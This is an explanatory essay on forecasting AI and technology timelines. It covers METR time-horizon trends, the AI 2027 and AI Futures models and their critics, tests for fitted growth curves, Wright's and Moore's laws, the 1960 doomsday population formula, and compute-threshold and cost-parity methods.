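In this model an automated coder needs a horizon of 125 years, which is 15.6 doublings from five hours. At a d of 1, these doublings require 15.6 times as much growth in effective compute as the first doubling. At 0.92 they require 9.1 times as much, and at 0.85 they require 6.1 times as much. The calendar dates can differ even more than these multiples do, because a slower path extends into years when growth in computing power may have slowed.

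In *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, the Japanese technology editor 一色 reports the default dates as May 2031 for the automated coder and July 2034 for superintelligence. The modelers define superintelligence as AI that exceeds the best humans by twice as much as the best humans exceed the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. One critic reran the model with d set to 1 and got much later dates for superintelligence, and another reader did the same for the automated coder.

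| Settings | Milestone | Date with d below 1 | Date with d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default, d = 0.92 | Automated coder | May 2031 | 2042 |
| Default, d = 0.92 | Superintelligence | July 2034 | After 2045 |
| Faster settings, d = 0.85 | Superintelligence | December 2027 | November 2034 |

In the AI Futures model's default settings, a change of 0.08 in the parameter d delays the automated coder by about 11 years. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that different values of d can move that milestone from 2028 to 2049. Its author preferred a model with eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures model, and left out the time horizon. The AI Futures modelers acknowledge that they based only some of their parameters on data and that the rest are "intuitive guesses".

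### Arguments for a ratio below 1

The modelers' most prominent argument is that if AI systems eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, their time horizon will have no upper limit. An exponential never reaches infinity, so growth must become faster than exponential at some point. A METR researcher calls this a good argument in a note on the limits of time horizons.

But it doesn't show when the doublings will start to speed up, or how sharply. The horizon could double at a constant rate for another ten years first. The AI 2027 modelers offered a version that is exponential up to a chosen point and superexponential after it, though one of them considered it fairly ad hoc.

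The argument from shared skills also applies to shorter tasks. A programmer who can plan a month's work, track down subtle bugs and recover from mistakes needs few new skills to keep going for a second month. The AI 2027 write-up guessed that going from one-week tasks to one-year tasks might be about twice as easy as going from one hour to one week. Each of those steps is about six doublings, so the guess matches a forecast in which each doubling takes 0.9 times as long as the one before (0.9 multiplied by itself six times is 0.53). Nobody had measured how hard either step is for an AI system.

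titotal doubted that it applies to language models, which learn from examples. Tutorials and worked examples are much more common for short tasks than for long ones. He thought an amateur could finish a one-week job by following tutorials, while a one-year job takes someone with years of experience.

AI could also accelerate the trend by doing part of the research that improves AI. The modelers keep this effect separate from d, and a forecaster who combines the two can easily count the same acceleration twice. The recent trend already includes whatever help AI has given researchers, so treating it as the pace of unaided humans and then adding a speed-up from AI gives dates that are too early. The AI Futures model contained this error until its developers corrected it in August 2026.

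### titotal's critique and the authors' replies

In June 2025 titotal objected that AI 2027's central superexponential curve, with both sources of acceleration included, missed METR's historical data. He also ran the research-speed formula backwards and found it implied that research in 2022 had gone at only about 0.6 times its 2024 speed. That is a much larger speedup than was believed by one of the modelers, who had separately guessed that AI tools made algorithmic progress just 3 to 30 percent faster than it would have been without them.

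titotal then fitted two accelerating curves to the METR data himself, with three adjustable constants each. One was the AI 2027 curve with each doubling 8.4 percent shorter than the last. The other was a curve of his own that never becomes infinite. Both fitted closely and the difference was negligible, but the first reaches an infinite horizon by 2030, when the second has only reached a few months.

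The modelers had also cited METR's finding that horizons were doubling every 3.5 months in 2024–2025, compared with every seven months since 2019. titotal answered that a recent speed-up is weak evidence for this particular curve. Developers had just begun training models to carry out long tasks, which could have moved the trend to a faster exponential or given it a one-time boost.

The modelers also saw evidence of acceleration in companies now releasing models sooner after finishing them. But if GPT-4 was ready seven months before its release and newer models only one month before theirs, the finished models are six months further apart than their release dates suggest. True progress would then be slower than METR's chart shows. Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

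The modelers replied that they preferred another version of their model, "benchmarks and gaps", which relies less on the time horizon. It starts from the date when AI matches the best human on RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks. In the write-up, a logistic curve fitted to RE-Bench scores gave an 80 percent interval for that date of early 2026 to early 2027. titotal found that the simulation instead used intervals the forecasters had entered themselves, and Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031. The modelers explained that they had started from the fit and adjusted for other factors. They agreed that they should have made this clear and that the model might be better without RE-Bench.

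They also conceded that a graph they had circulated as the AI 2027 trend did not come from the model and was not representative of it. They paid titotal $500 for the errors he found, and let α vary between simulations in a revised version of the model. But they held that his criticisms were not strong enough to overturn their core conclusion.

The two sides disagreed less about the shape of the curve than their argument suggests. In a later exchange with a different critic, one of the modelers wrote that the data did little to distinguish exponential from superexponential growth. He included the superexponential curve mainly for conceptual reasons. He found it very hard to believe that going from tasks that take a million years to tasks that take ten million would require as much effective compute as going from one hour to ten. That intuition, which many people will share, concerns task lengths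 far beyond any threshold in either model.

### What an infinite horizon would mean

METR grades models on whether they succeed at a task, regardless of how likely a person would be to succeed. As long as the success rate keeps falling as tasks get longer, it eventually drops below 50 percent, so the time horizon is finite. The AI 2027 write-up acknowledged this and instead made the weaker claim that horizons might become extremely large.

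The critic who reran the AI Futures model explained why the horizon might stay finite. Long tasks are partly harder and partly just longer. If a model fails because it can't see the solution, then a sufficiently capable model could succeed at any length. If it fails because it sometimes makes a mistake it cannot undo, every extra hour of work adds risk. Suppose the chance of such a mistake is ε for each hour of the task. The success rate on a task of t hours is then (1 − ε)^t, and the 50 percent horizon is approximately

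h = 0.693/ε

If a model has a 1 percent chance of failing in each hour of a task, its horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is 69 hours. Halving the chance of failure doubles the horizon, so if developers halve it at regular intervals, the horizon grows exponentially. The horizon becomes infinite only if the chance of failure falls to zero. METR's eight-hour tasks are both harder and longer than its short ones, so the trend combines the effects of difficulty and length and cannot show which will dominate later.

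Very long horizons are also hard to define. According to the METR note, every task in the suite is self-contained, whereas most work that takes people months involves collaboration. A three-year horizon could mean that an AI can do a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or that it can do one entirely alone. METR can't tell which from its data, because none of its tasks have a human in the loop. Forecasts that extend the curve to a threshold such as 125 years therefore reach lengths at which the horizon no longer has a clear meaning.

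### Horizons relative to human success rates

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes defining a model's horizon as the task length up to which the model succeeds more often than the human contractors who tried METR's tasks, because people fail long tasks too. On METR's fitted curve, the contractors' success rate falls to 50 percent at 98 minutes and to 22 percent at 16 hours. By this definition, a model could have an infinite horizon without being perfectly reliable.

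The calculation uses one logistic curve for the model and one for the humans. Each has an intercept a, which is higher for better performance on short tasks, and a slope b, which measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a_h and b_h for the humans, the two curves cross at a length h given by

log₂ h = (a − a_h)/(b − b_h)

OpenAI's GPT-5 has a human-relative horizon of 4.5 hours, about twice its 50 percent horizon. Across all the models, the human-relative horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50 percent horizon. If both exponential trends continue, the human-relative horizon would reach one month in December 2026 and the 50 percent horizon would reach it in November 2030.

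The post also compared an exponential with a hyperbola, using a version of the AIC adjusted for small samples. The hyperbola received 99 percent of the weight for the human-relative horizon and 45 percent for the 50 percent horizon. According to the post, the result depends heavily on which AI models the analyst includes, and the post left out GPT-2 and GPT-3.

Most of the difference comes from the formula. As a model's slope approaches the human slope, b − b_h approaches zero and the horizon grows toward infinity, even if the model's success rates have hardly changed. This happened when METR tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which had a slope of 0.40, close to the human slope of 0.38. The earlier GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a slope of 0.58.

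| Measure | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent horizon | 173 minutes | 289 minutes |
| Relative to METR's contractors | 440 minutes | 444 billion minutes |
| Relative to people who succeed half the time at 16 hours | 39.4 minutes | 35.9 minutes |

The 50 percent horizon rose 1.7-fold between the two models, while the human-relative horizon rose about a billionfold, to more than 800,000 years. Both the model and the humans have almost no chance of success on tasks that long, and the post says not to take the number literally. If the humans are assumed to be somewhat better, the human-relative horizon falls to 36 minutes and Opus 4.5 comes out slightly behind the earlier model.

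METR thinks its contractors had too little incentive to finish the long tasks, so the stronger human baseline may well be more realistic. The choice of baseline has less effect on the date when the fitted hyperbola becomes infinite, which is September 2026 with the measured success rates, December 2026 if people succeed half the time at 16 hours, and April 2027 if they succeed 80 percent of the time. But if the post's noisy trend in the slopes is extended instead, models catch up with the measured baseline only around 2029.

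Measuring against people is reasonable for deciding whether to hire a person or use a machine, but an employer would still need to know the model's success rate. A model that beats the contractors on month-long tasks might complete only a few in a hundred, since the contractors' success rate is about 3 percent on the fitted human curve.

### From time horizons to coding speed

The AI Futures modelers had already moved their own dates back when they introduced the December 2025 model. Its median for the superhuman coder was 2032, compared with 2027 to 2028 in the AI 2027 model. They said the date moved mainly because they expected less help from AI before it can fully automate coding. Lifland's personal median for the automated coder was mid-2032, with an 80 percent interval from 2027 to 2085.

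In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead stopped relying on the time horizon alone. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they admit that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does, and that disagreements about d lead to vastly different forecasts. They now give the most weight to "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies, and they use company revenue as a third method.

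Their simple version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially:

months to an automated coder = T × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1))

Here u is today's uplift, U is the uplift an automated coder would provide, and T is the doubling time. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, used u = 2x, U = 20x and T = five months, which gives 21 months, or May 2028. If uplift today were 1.04x, which he treats as about the lowest plausible value, the date would be spring 2030. At 4x, the average in a survey of Anthropic's staff, it would be September 2027.

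A range of two and a half years is much narrower than the two-decade range that d can produce, but it leaves out the uncertainty in the doubling time. The evidence for rapid growth comes largely from Anthropic's surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. The first figure is a median among heavy users of the company's coding tool and the second is a geometric mean, so they are not strictly comparable. People may also overestimate how much AI helps them.

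All three methods gave similar dates, which made the AI Futures Project somewhat more confident. The agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had chosen the inputs for each method. Kokotajlo guessed the parameters for all three of his forecasts. He did so before seeing the results, but the group acknowledges that it may have favored its existing views without noticing.

The August dates were slightly earlier than those of April 2026. Kokotajlo gave a 50 percent chance that a "superhuman AI researcher", one that makes a company's human researchers unnecessary, would arrive before 2029. Lifland's median was about 2030. Brendan Halstead gave a 60 percent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80 percent by January 2035. All these forecasts assume that companies go as fast as technically feasible.

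### How the assumed pace has held up

In the same update, the group estimated that events were moving at 70 to 90 percent of the pace forecast in *AI 2027*. At 75 percent, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60 percent in early 2028. The measures behind these averages differ widely. A critic of an earlier grading, which put the overall pace at 65 percent, pointed out that uplift had reached only 17 percent of its predicted level. Benchmark scores and data-centre construction had raised the average, although uplift matters most for judging whether AI is accelerating its own development.

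The group changed its forecast sharply three months later, after METR's study of Anthropic found scores rising nearly twice as fast as before. METR attributed perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI's contribution was five months ahead of the scenario. All of them now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

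The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. He also thought that much of the information had been available for months. If he is right, the revision was large partly because the group had been slow to respond to earlier evidence.

The new forecast relies heavily on one study that outsiders cannot fully check. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, and that the company redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. METR measured the pace by scores on well-specified tests, and those scores may improve faster than performance on ordinary work.

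According to Naam, data from OpenAI suggest that the length of real internal research tasks its systems complete 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than either the AI 2027 curve or an extension of METR's trend implied. His analysis uses little or no data from Anthropic, so it does not contradict METR's estimate for that company. The AI 2027 curve can therefore look too slow on one measure and much too fast on another in the same few months.

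## Testing a fit before trusting its forecast

Events take years to confirm or refute a growth curve, but a forecaster can find many of its weaknesses in existing data. Five tests work for any series, such as chip prices, world output or the length of tasks AI completes.

### Five tests for any series

One test is to refit the curve from several starting years and record the growth rate, doubling ratio and threshold date each time. The fit fails if the doubling ratio is below 1 for some starting years and above 1 for others, or if the threshold dates vary by more than the margin of error claimed for any one of them. For example, MIRI found that the cost of SRAM, a fast type of computer memory, fell steeply from 1980 to 1990 and more slowly afterwards, so fits starting in 1980 and 1990 would give different forecasts.

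When windows of different lengths give different forecasts, the longest is a sensible default unless something identifiable has changed. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) tested windows of 4 to 16 yearly changes on the costs of many technologies, and the longest gave the smallest forecast errors.

A forecaster can check whether a fit depends heavily on any single point by leaving out each point in turn and refitting. Points at the ends of a series usually matter most. Suppose the last of 11 yearly prices is too low by a factor of two. The estimated yearly fall in the natural log of price is then 0.07 too large if it is calculated from only the first and last prices, and 0.03 too large if it comes from a least-squares line through all 11. The same error in the middle year would change neither estimate.

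A fit fails this test if removing one data point makes the acceleration disappear or moves the forecast date by decades. The fit to world-output doublings up to 1975 fails, because adding one more doubling moved the predicted singularity by over 30 years. Prices from a single catalogue may share its mistakes, so the forecaster should also test the fit with all of them removed.

A forecaster should fit several curves to the same data, including a constant growth rate, a rate that changes once, an accelerating curve and a saturating one. If they fit about equally well but give very different dates, as the curves fitted to METR's time horizons did, the forecaster needs a reason other than fit to prefer one.

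To hindcast, the forecaster picks a past year, fits the curve using only earlier data, and compares the forecast with what followed. A forecast from one year could succeed by luck, so the forecaster repeats the test from several. The curve fails if its errors nearly all fall on the same side, if they exceed the stated margins too often, or if a plain exponential predicts better. The sigmoid fitted to METR's older data was never tested this way, and newer models soon passed its ceiling.

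A record of 38 yearly prices allows 528 hindcasts if each fit uses five yearly changes. Because they all reuse the same few decades of data, they provide much less evidence than 528 independent forecasts would.

To test whether growth is accelerating, a forecaster can simulate plain exponential growth. The forecaster estimates the average growth rate and the noise in the real series, then generates thousands of artificial series with that growth rate held constant, the same noise and the same dates. Each goes through the same steps as the real data, including any rule that keeps only record points. If more than about one in 20 artificial series bends upward as strongly as the real one, the apparent acceleration could easily be chance.

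Chance produces apparent acceleration more often than most people would guess. Suppose the cost of a technology falls by an average of 0.5 a year on a natural logarithmic scale, with a typical yearly shock of 0.24, figures that match historical transistor prices. Suppose also that 63 percent of each new shock carries over into the next year's change. In about a quarter of 20-year simulations, progress would look at least a fifth faster in the second decade than in the first, although the underlying rate never changed.

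Permanent shocks like these produce more false bends than the fading errors in the 2011 regression on computing data, so a finding of acceleration should hold under both kinds of noise.

### Wright's law, Moore's law and the record of hindcasts

The largest comparison of forecasting formulas is about the cost of products, from transistors to beer. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six formulas on 62 series of 10 to 39 years. Two of the formulas matter most here. The generalised form of Moore's law makes cost fall exponentially with time. Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 after studying aircraft production, makes it fall with cumulative production, x:

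cost = B × x^(−w)

B and w are constants. Each doubling of cumulative production multiplies cost by 2^(−w). For transistors, w is roughly 0.85, so each doubling cuts cost by about 45 percent.

Nagy and colleagues measured each error as the logarithm of the actual cost minus the logarithm of the forecast, so predicting twice the true cost counts the same as predicting half of it. They made 37,745 of these comparisons. Wright's law forecast costs most accurately, with Moore's law close behind. The square root of the error started at about 0.16 to 0.19 and grew by roughly 0.025 a year. With base-10 logarithms, a typical forecast is therefore wrong by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and nearly 3 after 20.

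Forecast errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. Beer and aluminium were among the easiest to forecast.

The comparison also shows why a forecaster needs hindcasts as well as a good fit. Nordhaus's formula, one of the six, combined time and cumulative production. It fitted past data well, but its errors on later data were so large and inconsistent that Nagy and colleagues removed it from the ranking. They attributed these errors to overfitting, in which extra constants let a formula fit the noise in a series as well as the trend.

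Wright's and Moore's laws perform so similarly because production usually grows exponentially. If cumulative production grows at a steady rate g, Wright's law makes cost fall at a steady rate of w × g, which is Moore's law. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) reports that cumulative transistor production grew by 0.582 a year on a natural logarithmic scale and that w was 0.849. Their product is 0.494, almost the same as the measured fall in cost of 0.498.

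Lafond and colleagues then ran their own hindcasts on 51 technologies. Their Wright's law forecasts used the actual later production figures, which a real forecaster would not have, but were still only slightly more accurate than the Moore's law forecasts. When one law's forecast was far off, the other's was usually off in the same direction.

The two laws give different forecasts once production stops growing at a steady rate. If production growth speeds up, Wright's law predicts that costs will fall faster, while Moore's law predicts that they will keep falling at the same rate. Nagy and colleagues had too few such cases to test this. They suspected that Moore's law would do worse over long periods, partly because of evidence for acceleration in computing. Lafond and colleagues cite contrary work by Magee and colleagues, who found costs falling exponentially even where experience, measured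 by patents, did not grow exponentially. Falling costs may also cause production to grow, since lower prices raise demand.

A forecaster who uses Wright's law also has to forecast production. *From Sputnik to Starship* does this for space launches. In its central scenario, the mass sent into orbit grows 13.3 percent a year, the average for 2010 to 2025, and the cost per kilogram falls from about $3,800 to $300 by 2040. The paper then recalculates the growth rate over windows of 10 and 30 years to get faster and slower scenarios, which amounts to a start-date test.

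### How the error grows

Farmer and Lafond treat progress as a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of cost changes by a fixed amount μ (the drift) plus a random shock of typical size K, and the shocks never fade. If the forecaster estimates μ and K from m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead, the expected squared error is

(error/K)² = (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

In the last bracket, the τ term comes from future shocks and the τ²/m term from error in estimating the trend, which shrinks as the record gets longer. The two terms are equal when the forecast horizon is as long as the record. At longer horizons, uncertainty about the trend is the larger source of error.

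When Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies, the squared errors were about twice as large as it predicted. The formula matched the errors at horizons of up to 20 years when they let 63 percent of each shock carry over into the following year. They checked this match against simulated copies of the whole dataset, and the remaining differences were no larger than chance would produce.

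Their transistor series has 37 yearly changes, with a μ of −0.50 and a K of 0.24. Cost therefore halves about every 1.4 years, and a thousandfold fall takes 13.8 years. The table applies their formula, including the spillover, to a forecast starting at the beginning of 2027. It assumes the historical averages still hold, so it illustrates the method rather than forecasting today's chip prices. DRAM is the main type of computer memory.

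| Series | Yearly changes used | Central date for a thousandfold fall | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 37 | 2040 | 2036–2048 |
| Transistors, shorter record | 15 | 2040 | 2035–2052 |
| Transistors, shorter still | 10 | 2040 | 2035–2056 |
| DRAM | 36 | 2042 | 2035–2061 |

Shortening the record moves the late end of the forecast range much further than the early end, because a small drop in an already slow rate causes a long delay. The record for DRAM is almost as long as the one for transistors, but its K is 0.38 and its range is more than twice as wide.

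The same method gives a much wider range for GPUs. Epoch AI's data on 470 chips implied that a thousandfold improvement in performance per dollar would take about 25 years, but the data cover only 15 years. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies have larger shocks, and their fitted line suggests a K of about 0.23 at this growth rate. With that value, the 95 percent range runs from about 13 to 77 years. In this model, adding more chips from the same 15 years would barely narrow the range, because a shock such as a shortage affects all of a year's chips.

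Even these ranges may be too narrow. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen significantly over the whole record. A forecaster halfway through the record could not have known which technologies would qualify. The model also assumes a constant average rate of progress, so its ranges do not account for possible acceleration.

Farmer and Lafond start each forecast from the latest price, whereas Nagy and colleagues extended a regression line, which can miss badly in the first year. When Nagy and colleagues made their forecast for solar power, its price had recently risen and was above their line, so the forecast implied a sharp drop within a year. Farmer and Lafond found their approach more accurate on average, especially over short periods. Nagy and colleagues had kept the regression partly because its errors were more stable.

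### The population formula that reached infinity in 2026

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published a formula for world population that reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. They had collected 24 population estimates from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted a hyperbola:

N = 179 billion/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people and t is the date in years, so 2026.87 is 13 November 2026. The exponent is so close to 1 that each doubling takes about half as long as the one before.

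The formula typically differed from the estimates by about 7 percent, and the researchers gave the date a standard error of only 5.5 years. According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), they argued that human populations can grow faster than exponentially because people can communicate and cooperate. They expected technology to keep everyone fed, but warned that their great-great-grandchildren would instead be "squeezed to death".

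The formula matched world population well for three decades. According to IBTimes UK, it was more accurate in the 1970s and 1980s than many demographers' projections. In 1987 Umpleby published a follow-up in *Science*, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The table compares the formula with actual population at the start of each year, in billions.

| Year | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
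| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |

Sources differ slightly on when population fell behind the formula's prediction. Willms writes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead in 1994, while IBTimes UK says it fell behind around 1993. The formula gives 5.6 billion for early 1994, which is close enough to the real figure that small differences between population estimates could explain the disagreement.

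The growth rate had diverged from the formula much earlier. UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity’s collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026) reports the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen's point that population growth peaked in the early 1960s, only a few years after the paper came out, whereas the formula implied that growth would keep speeding up. Between 1975 and 1990, it implied growth of about 2.3 percent a year, but actual growth was about 1.9 percent. The total still looked right because population had started above the curve. A forecaster who tracked the growth rate would have seen the problem years before one who tracked the total.

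The formula is a hyperbola, although UA.News calls it exponential. An exponential starting from 3 billion people in 1960 and growing 2 percent a year gives just under 10 billion for 2020, which is about a quarter too high. The hyperbola gave more than three times the actual population.

Von Foerster and his colleagues had run a kind of hindcast. They estimated that Charlemagne could have used the formula to predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Much of the improvement came from being closer to the date, since each error is between about a seventh and a quarter of the time that was left.

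Trying other curves would have given a better warning. *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page that lets readers adjust the formula, notes that an exponent of 1.17 also gives a reasonably good fit but puts the singularity around 2100, over 70 years later and far outside the published margin of error. A companion page, *Verhulst correction to Doomsday model*, adds a limit on growth and also gets a reasonable fit to population data. Neither page reports a formal comparison, but both show that a good fit is weak evidence for the predicted date.

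Population growth slowed and departed from the trend mainly because birth rates fell, according to the fact-checking outlet Faktoje (2024). IBTimes UK reports that the global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960. Von Foerster and his colleagues had estimated that stopping population growth would require cutting the birth rate to about half, which they thought would take deliberate and extraordinarily difficult measures. Their formula made growth depend only on the number of people already alive, so it could not represent a change in how many children people wanted.

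### Reporting a spread of dates

The confidence band around a single fitted line shows how uncertain the slope is, assuming that the line is the right type of curve and was fitted to the right period. Firms can lose money by relying on such a line. MIRI notes that after the 2011 floods in Thailand interrupted the fall in hard-drive prices, many computing providers struggled to offer services at the low prices they had planned for, and some failed to do so.

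A better report lists the curves and windows that passed the tests, gives each a weight and shows their forecast dates together. The next table does this for a thousandfold improvement in the performance per dollar of AI chips. The weights are only examples.

| Assumption | Years needed | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 2.5 years, the rate for all GPUs in 2006–2021 | 25 | 40% |
| Doubling every 3.7 years, the GPU rate after 2015 | 37 | 25% |
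| Doubling every 1.7 years, the spending-weighted rate for 2023–2025 | 17 | 15% |
| First doubling in 2.5 years, each later one 10 percent shorter | 16 | 10% |
| Growth levels off before reaching a thousandfold | Never | 10% |

With these weights, the chance of reaching the threshold is 25 percent within 17 years, 65 percent within 25 years and 90 percent within 37 years. The median is 25 years, but an average would be meaningless because one of the outcomes is never reaching the threshold.

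Each row also needs its own margin of error. The forecaster can run a simulation that picks a row at random according to its weight, draws a growth rate and yearly shocks for it, and records when the series crosses the threshold. Thousands of runs produce a range of crossing dates that reflects both uncertainty about the choice of curve and the noise around it.

If the record is long enough, the weights should reflect how well each curve did in hindcasts. If the record is too short, the weights are a judgement, and the forecaster should write them down before calculating any dates. Readers also need to see how the forecast changes with the weights. In this example, moving 30 percentage points of weight from the first row to the accelerating curve would reduce the median from 25 years to 17.

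The report should also include each curve's predictions for the next few years so that others can check them. After five years, the steady 2.5-year doubling gives a fourfold improvement and the accelerating curve gives 4.3-fold, too close to tell apart in noisy data. After ten years, the figures are 16-fold and 29-fold.

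## Turning a cost curve into a date for a task

A forecaster who expects computing to become a thousand times cheaper in 25 years must also decide how cheap it has to be to automate a task before predicting when that will happen. Forecasters have set this threshold in two ways. Some choose an amount of computing, such as the amount a brain performs or the amount needed to train a capable system. Others use cost parity, the point at which doing a task by machine costs no more than paying a person to do it.

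### Brains and training runs

Moravec scaled up from the retina to the whole brain. Counting the connections between brain cells gives a higher figure, close to the 10^16 calculations per second that Kurzweil used. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* multiplies 86 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 signals a second to get 1.7 × 10^16. One commenter thought the relevant rate was below ten signals a second. A rate of ten would make the estimate 20 times lower and, with a doubling time of 2.5 years, the forecast date almost 11 years earlier.

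If one 8-bit operation counts as one instruction, Nvidia's H100 had passed Moravec's threshold of 100 million MIPS for $1,000 by 2023, so his hardware forecast was about right. But his threshold covers only the computing needed to run the software, not the computing needed to train it. Epoch AI estimates that training the largest model of 2023 took roughly 10^25 operations.

Later forecasters based the threshold on the computing needed for training. Epoch AI names Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) as the work most similar to its own. Cotra estimated the computing needed to train a capable model by comparing it with several biological processes. Her low anchor was the roughly 10^24 operations that a brain does in 30 years at 10^15 operations a second. Her high anchor was all the computing that nervous systems did over evolution, about 10^41 operations. Hardware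 progress alone would take about 140 years to cover that range at a 2.5-year doubling time. She weighted these and other anchors, accounted for growth in spending and better algorithms, and got a median date of about 2050.

A later retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten was subtitled "Mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project." One reader replied that a reasonable variant of Cotra's model could have given earlier dates, so her result depended partly on choices the model left open. That is hard to dispute, since the anchors are 17 orders of magnitude apart.

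Epoch AI's "direct approach", from 2023, uses measurements of language models instead of biology. A model's error in predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) falls in a regular way as developers add parameters and training text, though never below a floor that reflects how unpredictable language is. The closer a model gets to that floor, the more text a judge needs to tell its writing from a person's. Epoch AI estimated how much computing it would take to train a model whose scientific writing passes for an expert's over roughly the length of a research paper.

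The answer depends enormously on the length. In the scaling law that Epoch AI uses, one part of the excess error falls with model size to the power 0.34 and the other with the amount of data to the power 0.28. If developers divide computing between the two in the best proportion, the excess error is proportional to

compute^(−0.34 × 0.28/(0.34 + 0.28)) = compute^(−0.154)

Halving the excess error roughly doubles the length of text a judge needs, and it takes about 90 times as much computing. Epoch AI's 80 percent interval for the required length runs from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. That 111-fold range corresponds to about 13 orders of magnitude of computing. Because the method gives an upper bound, Epoch AI pulled its estimates toward 10^25 operations, but they still span more than nine orders of magnitude.

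To get a date, Epoch AI multiplied projections of hardware price-performance, spending and algorithmic progress, and recorded when the product passed the threshold for "transformative AI", meaning AI whose wide use would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. In the model, the probability of reaching that threshold is 57 percent by 2030, 85 percent by 2050 and 91 percent by 2100. The median date is 2029, and the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile is 2025 to 2084. Much of the probability falls early because the model caps both spending and algorithmic gains. A simulation that hasn't reached the threshold before the caps take effect may take decades more to do so.

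Epoch AI presents these dates to illustrate what extrapolation gives, separate from its overall view. The assumed growth in spending is also unclear. In the main text, spending on training runs rises 146 to 246 percent a year, although the text cites a historical range of 26 to 151 percent. The appendix still lists an average of 63 percent. A tenfold increase in spending would take about two years at the middle of the first range and nearly five years at 63 percent.

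### When the threshold is a thousandfold too low

Kurzweil's two estimates for the brain are about ten doublings apart, which is about 25 years if the doubling time is 2.5 years. Getting the price wrong by a factor of two moves the date by only 2.5 years.

An accelerating curve shrinks this gap. In the table, the lower threshold is ten doublings away and the higher one is ten doublings beyond it. The first doubling always takes 2.5 years.

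| Length of each later doubling | Years to lower threshold | Years to higher threshold | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the one before | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 5 percent shorter | 20 | 32 | 12 |
| 10 percent shorter | 16 | 22 | 6 |

In the last row, the choice of brain estimate matters less than the doubling ratio. Changing the ratio from 0.95 to 0.9 moves the date for reaching the higher threshold ten years earlier.

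Thresholds also differ between kinds of work. Moravec's paradox is that tasks people find effortless, such as seeing and grasping, often need far more computing than tasks they find hard, such as mathematics. In an example from Bara (2025), *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, replacing an hour of human physical work takes ten million times as much computing as replacing an hour of cognitive work. If the world's computing capacity starts at 10^22 operations a year and grows about 22 percent annually, machines in this example can take over the cognitive work after 11.5 years and the physical work after 92.

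The parameters are rough, and the starting value seems to contain a unit error. Bara's introduction gives global capacity as 10^22 FLOPS, which normally means operations per second, or about 3 × 10^29 operations per year. With that yearly figure as the starting value, capacity already exceeds the cognitive threshold by more than a millionfold and reaches the physical threshold in about six years instead of 92.

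### The date of cost parity

A forecast of cost parity doesn't need an estimate of the brain. Let M be today's machine cost per finished task, H the cost of having a person do it, and f the factor by which the machine cost falls each year. After t years the machine costs M/f^t. Setting this equal to H and taking logarithms gives

t = ln(M/H)/ln f

Suppose a machine costs ten times the wage for a task. If its cost falls tenfold a year, it matches the wage in one year. If it falls fivefold a year, this takes 1.4 years. If the cost per finished task stops falling, the yearly factor f is 1 and ln f is zero, so the cost never matches the wage.

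A mistake in today's costs matters more when costs fall slowly. If the machine actually costs 100 times the wage, a tenfold error, the date moves by one year if costs fall tenfold each year, but by nearly six years at the 49 percent yearly improvement that Epoch AI found for recent AI chips. Rising wages bring parity closer, but the effect is noticeable only when machine costs fall slowly.

The formula also assumes that a machine can already do the task. If AI first succeeds at a task in 2028 and costs ten times the human wage, the forecaster counts the years to cost parity from 2028. A forecaster therefore needs one curve for ability and another for cost.

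### Prices per token, per score and per task

AI companies mostly charge by the token, so token prices are the easiest to collect. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that the median price fell from about $30 per million tokens in early 2023 to under $0.50 in early 2026, roughly a fourfold drop each year. Prices ranged from one cent to $150 per million tokens, and the models on sale changed over those years, so the median may have fallen partly because sellers added more small, cheap models.

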